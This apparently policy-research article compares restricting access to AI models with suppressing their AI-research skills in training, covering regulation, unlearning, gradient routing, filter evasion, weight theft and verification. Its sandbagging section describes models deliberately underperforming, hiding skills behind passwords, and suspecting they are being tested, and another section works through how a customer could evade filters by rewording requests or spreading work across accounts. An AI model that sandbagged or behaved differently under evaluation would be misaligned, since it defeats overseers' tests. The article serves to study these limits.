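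Anthropic plans to go beyond occasional reviews and place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company. It says they will have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and will verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the 26%. Evaluators who stay for a year would be harder to mislead with a carefully chosen sample than visitors who leave after 11 weeks. But they would also depend more on Anthropic's cooperation, unless a law or contract protected their access.

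Governments learn about internal models partly because companies choose to tell them. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra, a model with strong hacking skills.

### Do any rules limit the use itself?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI's role in research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Based on an assessment by colleagues at METR, Cotra concluded that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold.

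On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Meeting the threshold does not require it to stop. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but Axios reported that it withdrew this commitment in February.

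In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made a firmer promise for a more extreme case, saying it would halt further development at the "critical" level of AI self-improvement until it had specified suitable safeguards. One sign of that level was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company moving at twice its old pace would be far below that threshold.

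California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The law lets each company decide how much internal use is acceptable. It defines catastrophic risk by the possible harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, so faster research alone doesn't count.

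California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework. If a developer promised in its framework to limit agents to a certain share of its chips, the state could enforce that promise. But the developer has to make the promise first, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to keep the promise vague.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law doesn't contain that ban.

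The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to limiting use. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They have to consider the model's ability to automate AI research, among other abilities. However, signing is voluntary, and each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

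It is also unclear how far the code applies to models that never go on sale. The EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies follow, mainly covers models on the European market. The Act's explanatory text excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer might argue that this exclusion covers a private research agent. If the agent helped build a model that later went on sale, a regulator could reply that the agent was essential to that product.

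The two American laws require plans and reports, and the European code adds a duty to stop that depends on the company's own judgement. None of them caps the number of research agents, the share of computing power or the pace of progress.

### What keeping the agents inside gains and costs

A developer can monitor a model more closely when it has fewer users. Anthropic can check each internal agent's action before it happens and ask the responsible employee what the agent was doing. Customers run Claude on their own machines and in their own projects, where Anthropic sees much less. If a fault appears, the company can withdraw the model from a few thousand employees without breaking anyone else's products, as happened when Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 in June.

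Keeping a model internal also gives the developer time to fix faults before outsiders can exploit them, but fewer people look for those faults. Researchers at Amazon, not Anthropic, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June order. A company can invite outside testers before release, but they seldom try as many unusual things as millions of customers do.

A fault in an internal agent can also do more damage, because the agent may work on the code that trains the next model, or near the weights, while a customer's agent usually works on the customer's files. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August risk report included a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A company can supervise its agents closely, but it has to do so for every system, including those set up in a hurry.

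Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, a small public model. METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. People who look only at public models may therefore not notice a change in pace until months after it begins, leaving lawmakers and outside safety researchers less time to respond.

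The gap between private and public models can also grow. Suppose the best agents let a developer work at twice the old pace, while an equally advanced rival with only public models works at one and a half times the old pace. After a year, the developer has done work that would once have taken 24 months, and the rival has done 18 months' worth. The rival is then six months behind at the old pace, or four months at its current pace. Leaks and published research would narrow the gap, while deliberately weaker public versions, such as Fable 5.2, would widen it. Such a gap gives a few companies more power over everyone else.

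Finally, keeping a model internal makes its weights more valuable to a thief, because no customer can buy access to its skill. Stealing a public model's weights frees the thief from its filters and bans, but the thief could already have paid for most of its skill. A developer can keep an internal model on fewer servers and off other companies' clouds, which makes it easier to guard. But it still has to run wherever the 30,000 agents work, and the employees and agents who maintain those servers need some access to them.

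## Can the skill be weakened in the model instead?

While training Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic limited the model's gains in some AI research skills, such as optimising kernels and improving language model architectures, which left it roughly on par with Opus 5.5 in these areas. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the change did not affect related abilities such as agentic coding.

Both versions share the same weights, so this limit, unlike a filter, applies to every customer, including the organisations that Anthropic has vetted for Mythos 5.2.

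The limit still leaves the model with a lot of skill. Anthropic considers Opus 5.5, which dates from September, good enough at frontier development that the company filters those requests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. A customer who asks Fable 5.2 for a kernel may therefore get one as good as a skilled engineer's, though probably not the best one Anthropic could have trained the model to write.

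### How much did Anthropic hold back?

That depends on how good the model would have been without the limit. Mowshowitz noted that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one, so Anthropic did give up some skill. Scores on ordinary coding tests give a rough idea of how far ahead of Opus 5.5 the model might otherwise have been. The FrontierCode scores below come from NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*, and the others come from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

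| Coding test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 45.5% | 32.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67.6% | 66.4% | 55.8% |
| CursorBench 4.0 | 60% | 58% | – |
| ProgramBench | 85.6% | 91.2% | 87.6% |

On most of these tests, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by one to four points. If its lead in kernels would have been just as small, Anthropic gave up little by keeping the two models level there. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. Giving up a lead of that size in AI research would be a much bigger loss.

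The scores mostly support Anthropic's claim that agentic coding did not get worse. Fable 5.2 also beat its predecessor by 69.9% to 56.3% on FrontierSWE v2, another agentic coding test, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The exception is ProgramBench, where Fable 5.2 did worse than both older models. This could be a side effect of the training limit, but Fable 5.1 was already behind Opus 5.5 there, and a drop of two points may be chance. The best test would compare Fable 5.2 with a copy that Anthropic trained the same way but without the limit.

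Some of METR's tests measure these skills quite directly. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. One of them, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Contestants save time mainly by writing faster kernels, changing the architecture and improving the training method. The result is a time, so an evaluator can easily compare two versions of a model.

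Help Net Security doesn't name the method Anthropic used. The phrase about limiting gains suggests that the company withheld some practice tasks. But if it had done so from the beginning and changed nothing else, an early version probably wouldn't have been stronger. Anthropic may have gone back to an earlier point in training and repeated the later part without those tasks. It may also have trained a strong model to do worse, or given METR a version from a separate training run. The method matters because it is harder to teach a model a skill it never learned than to bring out one it has but doesn't show.

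### Leaving material out of the training data

The most thorough approach is to remove documents about the subject from the training data before pretraining. Like a request classifier, such a filter can work in stages to save computing power. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) first used a list of suspicious terms to select documents for a closer look, then used a small classifier to decide which of those to discard.

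Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and filtered the training data to remove text on topics closely related to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on questions about those topics, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, in up to 10,000 steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had received safeguards only after training. The fine-tuning used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, which had used about 550 billion tokens. But 300 million tokens is still a lot for a person to collect, equal to 30,000 scientific papers if each contains 10,000 tokens. The study also contains instructions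 for having a model rewrite a scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam, which can produce much more training text from a small collection of papers.

A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if someone includes it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. This is a serious weakness of filtering for AI development work, because chip makers publish manuals to help people write good kernels, and an agent can read the manual before it starts. The developer could only stop this by restricting what the agent may read, which would itself be an access restriction.

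It is also hard to decide which documents to remove. An explanation of how to multiply large tables of numbers on a graphics chip is useful for training language models, but also for weather forecasts and video games. A narrow filter would leave the explanation in, while a broad one would make the model worse for customers with no interest in AI research. Filtering happens before pretraining, so a developer has to train the model again to correct a mistake.

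### Withholding practice and reward

A developer can instead let the model read about kernels but not practise writing them through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an automatic scorer rates several attempts at each task, and the training software makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kernels suit this method unusually well because a program can check a kernel's output and time how long it takes to run.

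For example, the model might write eight kernels for the same operation. Two give wrong results and get no reward. The other six are correct, and the fastest, which takes half as long as the slowest, gets the highest reward. Over thousands of such tasks, the model learns useful habits, such as dividing a table into blocks that fit into the chip's small, fast memory.

The developer can also keep these tasks but give every correct kernel the same reward, regardless of speed. The model would still learn to write working code for the chip, with much less pressure to make it fast. This is a fairly precise way to limit a skill without affecting the rest of the model, and it requires no change to pretraining.

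However, models can improve at tasks they have not practised. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic deliberately avoided cybersecurity-related tasks when it trained Claude Opus 5. The model couldn't combine many software exploits on the fly as Mythos 5 could, but its overall ability on such dangerous tasks was clearly closer to Mythos 5's than to the older Opus 4.8's. Mowshowitz suspected that Opus 5's smaller size also limited its abilities, and expected the approach to only delay the problem.

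This case is much less informative than a controlled experiment, because Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models and outsiders can't take Opus 5, add the missing practice and measure how quickly it catches up. It would probably catch up faster than a weak model, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and even a model that solves only one task in ten produces some.

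In another example, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz reported that, according to Anthropic, the model had improved even at robotics tasks it had never been explicitly trained on. If better vision and reasoning can raise a model's skill with robot arms that much, better mathematics and programming should raise its skill with kernels too.

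### Unlearning a skill after training

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the skill. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. In a common method called RMU, the training software runs the texts to be forgotten through the model and changes some of the weights until the activations in one layer point in a random direction. The later layers can't make much use of this scrambled input. The software also penalises changes in the activations for ordinary text, so the rest of the model's knowledge stays mostly intact.

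Unlearning can be quite shallow. Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) found that a few steps of fine-tuning easily reverse current unlearning methods. They also tested an idealised method, in which they trained one model that had never seen the unwanted material, then trained a second model that had seen it to imitate the first. The second model could give nearly the same answers as the first, but fine-tuning still brought the material back easily, so testing only the models' answers would have missed the difference.

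The researchers solved this by distilling the unlearned model into another one. If the new model starts from random weights, it has no stored skill to recover. It learns only what its teacher shows, and the teacher no longer shows the unwanted skill. Starting from random weights is expensive, however, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model.
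2. Make a copy and partly overwrite its weights with random noise, which damages both wanted and unwanted skills.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model until the wanted skills return.

More noise makes the unwanted skill harder to recover but also requires more training in the third step.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model, with a few hundred million weights, while keeping addition and subtraction. This test is closer to AI development work than a test of biology facts is, because the skills overlap and a model could in principle multiply by repeated addition. Across the arithmetic and language experiments, the strongest version of UNDO resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computing power as training from scratch, and the researchers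 had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

For a frontier model with a 90-day training run, using 60% to 80% more compute would mean another 54 to 72 days on the same chips. Few companies would accept that delay for a safety measure alone. But developers often distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones anyway, and Lee and colleagues point out that they could add an unlearning step before distilling. A company could then sell a distilled copy of the unlearned version and keep the original, its strongest research model, for its own research.

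The researchers also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. This test is more realistic, but it doesn't measure the ability to complete a long engineering project.

### Confining a skill to removable parts

A developer can also plan for the removal before training begins by reserving some weights for the unwanted skill. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which weights learn from which examples.

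After each example, training software calculates a gradient, a number for every weight that indicates how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. It then updates each weight with a simple rule:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

If the software replaces a gradient with zero, the corresponding weight stays the same. The developer can therefore choose which parts of the model learn from a document.

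*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) refined this idea in a method called selective gradient masking. When the model reads a document labelled as biology, the software sets the gradients of all the ordinary weights to zero, so only the reserved weights learn from it. When the model reads a document that the developer wants it to learn from normally, the software temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the model learns to make predictions without them. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

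The earlier form of gradient routing blocked the signal passing backwards through the model's activations. This also changed the gradients of weights elsewhere, and some of the unwanted knowledge could still enter ordinary weights. Masking the gradients of the weights themselves is less disruptive and lets less of that knowledge into ordinary weights.

The main advantage of gradient routing over filtering is that the labels don't have to be perfect. If a filter misses a document about viruses, the model learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved weights already handle that subject, so they tend to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled documents about it. Cloud and colleagues found that the method confined skills even when they applied it to only a limited part of the relevant data.

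*Beyond Data Filtering* reports removing knowledge of biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, the method removed as much biology as filtering did while losing less other knowledge. Fine-tuning took seven times as many steps to restore the biology as it did after RMU. This is a clear improvement, but the model was about 27 times smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and Wikipedia is much tidier than the web pages and code that commercial models train on.

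Removable parts would be especially convenient for a company that wants to restrict access. It could train one model, keep the reserved weights in a full version for its own staff or vetted customers, and delete them from the public version. The safety laboratory that needs fast kernels would use the full version, while other customers would use the public one, from which no prompt could easily extract the skill.

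Moving a skill into removable parts is harder once the model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried this with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many smaller networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers added new experts, trained the model to use them for hazardous biology, and then deleted the new experts.

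Gradient masking alone had little effect. After the deletion, the model still scored 68.4% on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing would give 25%. Masking kept new biology out of the original experts but didn't remove the biology they already contained. The researchers added one mechanism that removes biology knowledge from the original experts and another that directs biology questions to the new ones. Using both left less biology knowledge in the model, but leaving out either one raised the score again, to 65.9% in one case and 70.2% in the other.

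Even with both mechanisms, deleting the new experts left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the biology score in the rest of the model. A cleanup step then removed those points. If the cleanup works like ordinary unlearning, the knowledge it removed may be easier to restore than the knowledge in the deleted experts.

### Why AI development is harder to remove than biology

Most of these experiments removed factual knowledge. A model can't deduce which mutation helps a particular virus spread, because someone had to discover it in a laboratory. But much of AI development follows from mathematics and programming that the model needs for other tasks.

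A well-known trick for fast kernels shows how little special knowledge may be necessary. In one step of a language model's calculation, the program sums e raised to each score in a row. To avoid enormous numbers, it subtracts the largest score, m, so that each score x contributes e^(x − m). A simple kernel reads the whole row to find m, then reads it again to calculate the sum, which is slow because moving numbers in and out of memory often takes longer than the arithmetic.

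A faster kernel reads the row once, in blocks, and keeps a running sum. If a later block contains a score, n, larger than the previous largest score, m, the kernel multiplies the running sum by e^(m − n) and continues. This works because e^(x − m) × e^(m − n) = e^(x − n), so one multiplication corrects every earlier term. With scores of 1 and 3 in one block and 5 in the next, the kernel gets the same answer as the slow version, about 1.15.

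Human engineers needed some insight to see that this would be useful, but a model that knows school algebra and knows that memory is slow could rediscover it. The developer can remove every description of the trick from the training data, but also removing the rule for multiplying powers would make the model useless for science.

An agent can also find good solutions by trial and error. It can write many kernels, time each one, and keep the fastest. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing an excellent kernel, 200 independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one. If weaker training halves the chance per attempt to 0.5%, the chance over 200 attempts falls to 63%, but 400 attempts bring it back to 87%. Weaker training therefore doubles the number of attempts the agent needs but doesn't prevent the search. Improving a model's architecture is harder to do this way because each attempt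 may require a training run.

AI development also involves many kinds of work, some much more specialised than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that, without human help, the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

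Monitoring a training run mostly means reading logs, noticing that a number looks wrong and finding the cause. Any company with a large website needs the same ability, so a developer would struggle to suppress it in a model without losing customers. Inference code requires more knowledge of particular chips, and the low success rate leaves more room for specialised practice to help. The same is probably true of kernels. This may be why Anthropic limited help with kernels and architecture research but not general coding, though it means Fable 5.2 can still do much of the surrounding work.

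Anthropic seems to have kept a specialised skill at the same level in Fable 5.2 while the model's general programming improved. That is a much smaller change than reducing a model's biology knowledge almost to the level of guessing, but it happened in a large commercial model and in a subject where the overlap makes removal harder. One explanation is that ordinary programming and mathematics get a model to about the level of Opus 5.5, and any further improvement requires special practice. Another is that Fable 5.2 would have been only slightly better than Opus 5.5 even without the restriction.

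Holding skill at writing kernels at the same level should get harder in later models. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46%. A model that is far better than Opus 5.5 at mathematics, debugging and chip design will probably write better kernels too, even if it is never trained to write them. To keep that model level with Opus 5.5, Anthropic might have to train it to write worse kernels than it could.

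### Is the skill gone, or does the model just not show it?

A model may score low on a kernel test because it lacks the skill, because the evaluator used a poor prompt, or because training taught it to hold back. To tell these apart, an evaluator should first try to get the model's best performance, with clear instructions, examples of excellent kernels, the right tools and many attempts. Even developers don't always manage this with their own models. In one safety test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had so much trouble bringing out the model's full ability that it was less confident in the result, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

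Anthropic also checked whether that model was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It had a model search 1,000 randomly sampled records from tests of dangerous abilities for signs of sandbagging or refusal. These included tests of two partly trained versions and the final one. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz doubted that developers could rely on this for long.

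Reading the model's reasoning would be even less useful if a developer had trained it to write mediocre kernels, because the model would produce the kind of code that training had rewarded without needing to plan any deception. Help Net Security also reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, which makes it harder to assume that they behave the same way in tests and in ordinary use.

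Retraining provides stronger evidence. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on a small number of excellent examples and measures how quickly it improves. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tried this on models they had trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations often restored the full skill, and demonstrations of one hidden skill sometimes restored others.

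To test Fable 5.2 in this way, Anthropic could give it 100 excellent kernels that multiply matrices and then ask it for kernels that sort numbers, so that it couldn't do well just by copying the examples. Quick improvement alone wouldn't prove much, because a capable model learns any new skill quickly. Anthropic would need to give the same examples to a comparison model, ideally a version of Fable 5.2 that had never practised writing kernels. If Fable 5.2's sorting kernels became twice as fast and the comparison model's barely changed, Fable 5.2 probably had the skill before it saw the examples.

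Opus 5.5 would be a poor comparison model for Fable 5.2, even though it has about the same kernel skill. Fable 5.2 is stronger at other difficult technical tasks, so it might learn faster from the same examples even if it has no hidden skill.

Evaluators can also make small random changes to a model's weights. This normally makes a model worse, but Cameron Tice and colleagues found in 2024 that it can improve a model that is holding back, because the noise disrupts the learned habit more than the underlying skill. The test takes little compute and needs no examples of good work. But it can miss a hidden skill, so a negative result is weak evidence that the skill is gone.

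No test can show that a skill is gone in an absolute sense, since enough training can teach a model almost anything. A more useful standard is whether restoring the skill takes about as much training as teaching it to a similar model that never had it. UNDO met this standard in small models when it matched the results of training on perfectly filtered data. An unlearned model that regains the skill after a few training steps doesn't meet it.

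Training a model to do badly also creates a problem for other safety tests. Evaluators need to know the best a model can do, so they rely on it to try. If a developer rewards mediocre work on AI research tasks, the model may learn only to write slower kernels, or it may learn something more general, such as doing less than its best whenever a task looks like sensitive research. The more general habit could make it appear safer than it is in cybersecurity or biology tests. A model that never learned to write excellent kernels doesn't carry this risk, because its best effort produces ordinary ones.

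Only people who can change the weights can run the retraining and noise tests. An outside evaluator with ordinary API access can measure how well Fable 5.2 writes kernels, but needs Anthropic's help to find out how quickly the model could learn to write better ones. Anthropic's comparison with Opus 5.5 therefore shows how the released model performs, but not how much of the early version's extra skill is still in the weights.

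## Which is easier to enforce, an access limit or a weaker model?

An access restriction takes effect on the servers that run a model, while skill suppression changes the model's weights. Most of the differences in this table follow from that.

| Criterion | Access restriction | Skill suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | Everyone who runs the model for customers, including cloud companies | The team that trains the model |
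| What an evader needs | One request that gets past the checks, or someone else's account | Many attempts and a way to score them, or the weights and the means to retrain them |
| If someone steals or publishes the weights | The restriction disappears | The limit remains until someone retrains the model |
| Effect on legitimate work | Can differ by customer and project | The same for everyone |
| Time to correct an error | Hours or days | Weeks or months |
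| Running cost | Checks on every request, and staff for vetting and complaints | Almost nothing per request, but extra work on each new model |
| What an outsider can verify | That the filter works on the accounts tested | That the model does badly on the tests used |

A weaker model is easier to enforce against ordinary customers than an access limit, because no clever wording or false identity can bring out a skill the model doesn't have. But a developer can target an access limit much more precisely and correct it much sooner. Neither works well against a group that has the weights and can retrain them, though retraining a weaker model would take that group some time.

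### Where each limit has to work

A filter has to run wherever customers use the model, including on other companies' clouds. If a cloud company forgot to connect the filter in a new data centre, customers there would get the model's full skill. Skill suppression avoids this risk because the weights don't contain the skill, so a cloud company can't accidentally give it to customers.

Either way, the developer has to be consistent across its models. If Fable 5.2 has no filter for frontier development, a customer whose request Opus 5.5 blocks can get equally good help from Fable 5.2. It costs twice as much, according to Clubic's *Claude Fable 5.2 et Mythos 5.2 lancés en même temps par Anthropic* (2026), but that would hardly deter a company training a frontier model.

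Access restrictions can spare more legitimate work than weakening the model does. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported on a public test of kernel writing for a workstation graphics card. Fable 5's code ran 18.71 times as fast as the baseline, and Opus 4.8's ran 14.4 times as fast. Fable 5's higher score suggests that the filter didn't interfere, since a fallback answer would have come from Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had instead weakened Fable 5's kernel writing to Opus 4.8's level, everyone with this card would have received code that takes 30% longer to run.

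Models can also differ in the kind of help they give. A post on the forum LessWrong, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, from 10.5 passes over the images to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable 5 added new ideas to the best existing solution. A student using a weakened model might get only the shorter schedule.

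However, a filter that exempts small experiments also exempts some work that advances the frontier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or about 10²¹ calculations in total. At a realistic 400 trillion calculations per second for each chip, eight chips finish that in under four days, or about 29 chip-days. The vetting programme sketched above allows a university group 5,000 chip-days, enough for about 170 such projects.

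A limit on scale would still let researchers get most ideas, but without large experiments they would find it harder to choose between them, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A deliberately weakened model gives both rivals and students worse help at every scale.

#### Correcting a limit, or dropping it

In June, Anthropic replaced the hidden filter within two days of launch without having to change Fable 5's own weights. A mistake in training takes longer to fix. If the limit on Fable 5.2 had also made the model worse at weather simulations, Anthropic might have trained a small set of extra weights as a patch, but a proper correction might have had to wait for the next release. Fable 5.2 came out about two months after Fable 5.1.

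A company can quickly change an access limit, whether to correct a mistake or to drop the limit altogether. If a rival releases a better model, the company can loosen its filter the next day to win back customers, and outsiders may not notice. Weakening the model is a more credible commitment because the company has to train and test another version to restore the suppressed skill. It is less credible if the company already has a stronger version.

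Access restrictions also cost more to run. The developer has to pay people to vet customers and handle complaints for as long as the model is on sale, even if the classifiers use little computing power. With skill suppression, most of the cost comes during training, when the developer designs the limit and tests for side effects. It has to repeat this work for each new model.

Perhaps the best argument for access restrictions is that they let a company release a model it would otherwise withhold. Mowshowitz made this argument about Fable 5, whose safeguards triggered on roughly 5% of an ordinary mix of queries. Without these filters, customers would realistically have gotten Opus for every query rather than an unrestricted Mythos, so they were better off with the filters. The argument is weaker for AI development than for biology or cybersecurity because Anthropic could also limit the relevant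 skills in training, as it did with Fable 5.2.

### Four users who want a faster kernel

Suppose one developer sells a model with its full kernel-writing skill, but uses a filter, vets customers and monitors usage. Another sells a model with that skill suppressed and has no such checks. Four users want the fastest possible kernels for training a large language model.

#### A company that obeys its contract

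If the contract forbids the project, this company won't ask either developer for the kernel. A filter is still useful when the terms are unclear or when an agent drifts into restricted work without being told to, because the company can see the block and learn that it may have reached the limit. If the project is permitted, the developer that limits access can vet the company and give it the model's full skill. The developer that weakened its model can only give it a slower kernel, which protects nobody in this case.

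Published weights create a risk even with a company that intends to follow the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, cites research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it. Standard tests often miss the change. A suppressed skill might return in a similar way if the company fine-tuned the model on its own graphics code.

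#### A company willing to break its contract

This company needs only one successful request for each kernel to get around the access restriction. If the filter blocks 90% of its disguised requests and each new wording has an independent chance of getting through, the company has a 65% chance of at least one answer in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that catches one disguise will often catch the next. Monitoring may also connect the blocked requests and lead the developer to close the account. The company may do better to divide the work among several accounts or buy access from a reseller.

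Once a request for a kernel gets past the access limit, the full-strength model answers it. If the gap is as large as in the test Clark described, the kernel will be 1.3 times as fast as one from the weaker model. For a 90-day training run that would spend 30% of its time on the slower kernel, that saves about six days.

Rewording a request doesn't get better help from the suppressed model. The company gets a decent kernel on its first attempt, but has to generate and time many versions to get an excellent one. The filter blocks most restricted requests, but any that get past it receive full help. With the weaker model, everyone gets some help, though seldom the best its developer could provide. Suppression to the level of Opus 5.5 is therefore inadequate for a developer that wants to deny rivals any useful help, however well it enforces the limit.

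#### A state-backed group with stolen weights

A group that steals the model can run it on its own machines, without the developer's filter, vetting or monitoring. The access restriction then fails completely, and the developer can't restore it with an update or by closing an account. Scher thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so the group doesn't need a huge data centre like the one the developer used to train it.

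A suppressed model would give the group slower kernels at first. To restore the skill, the group would have to retrain the model with excellent examples or with practice tasks that it can score automatically. A state with its own AI companies could probably supply both. If the group also stole the developer's training code and practice tasks, it could restore the skill in much the same way that the developer would have taught it.

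The thieves would also prefer the strongest version they could reach. If they steal an unsuppressed version that the developer keeps for its own research, weakening the public model makes no difference. Skill suppression helps most when the public version is easier to steal than the internal one, as it plausibly is because it runs on many more servers.

#### A team with the money and skill to fine-tune

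If the weights stay on the developer's servers, a team that wants a model to write kernels can't freely retrain either the access-restricted model or the weakened one. It can try to evade the access restriction like any other customer, or it can train another developer's open-weight model to write kernels. Neither an access limit nor a weaker model prevents the second option.

If the developer publishes the weights, the access restriction disappears for this team too. Özcan and colleagues note that a developer can't recall published weights and that licence terms are hard to enforce. Their example is the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Of the two limits, only skill suppression still works after publication, and the team then has to pay for retraining to restore the skills.

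Fine-tuning a weakened model to restore its abilities might cost a modest amount. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning on about 0.05% as much text as their original training used. For a frontier model trained on 20,000 chips for 90 days, the same share would be 900 chip-days, or two weeks on 64 chips. A team that needed ten times as much would use 9,000 chip-days, which would cost about $650,000 at an illustrative price of three dollars per chip-hour.

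Few students could pay that, but a company planning a frontier training run could. The estimate is rough because *Deep Ignorance* tested small models on biology. A model that already programs well, and whose training only left out some practice tasks, may need much less retraining.

### What could an outsider verify?

A government, or a rival that has accepted similar limits, might want proof that a restriction works. A paper by Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, examines a much stricter case, an international agreement to halt research that makes frontier models more capable. The paper lists 28 measures that could help governments verify compliance, including search warrants and inspectors inside companies. Few companies would grant such powers voluntarily, so the measures give a rough idea of how much outsiders could learn under favourable conditions.

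#### Does the filter run on all traffic?

An outsider can test a visible filter by sending restricted requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. The company was testing general ability, not the filter, but any evaluator can count fallbacks that are visible.

A hidden filter leaves no such record. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reports that people learned about Fable 5's first filter from a passage in the 319-page system card, which Jonathon Ready drew attention to. If Anthropic had omitted the passage, a customer who received poor training code would have had little reason to suspect that a policy was the cause.

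Suppose inspectors open accounts in several countries and on several clouds, then send 3,000 restricted requests. If the filter blocks them all, the inspectors can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 requests of the same kind. But this result covers only the kinds of account they used, so it wouldn't reveal an exemption for the developer's own staff or an important business partner. Outsiders couldn't independently evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly.

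Inspectors with access to the servers could detect unfiltered traffic by comparing the number of answers the model produced with the number of checks the filter made. But the developer's software would normally produce both numbers, and a developer that wanted to hide a route could leave its traffic out of both counts. The inspectors would therefore also have to account for every chip that could run the model.

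Scher expects that it would be easy to add AI research to the uses that companies' classifiers already look for, but very hard to prove to inspectors that the classifiers cover all use of the model. If a developer has 100,000 chips and the inspectors account for 99.9% of them, 100 chips are unaccounted for. If a copy of the model needs 16 chips, the developer could run six copies without the classifiers, and each copy could serve many agents at once.

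Even with complete coverage, the filter could miss restricted work that users or models disguise. Inspectors could keep updating the classifier, but they would need to study real traffic, and customers might object to a foreign government reading their code. Scher suggests automated reviews that show inspectors only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. Someone would still have to check that the automated reviewer is competent and that the developer runs it every time.

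#### Is the weaker model weak enough?

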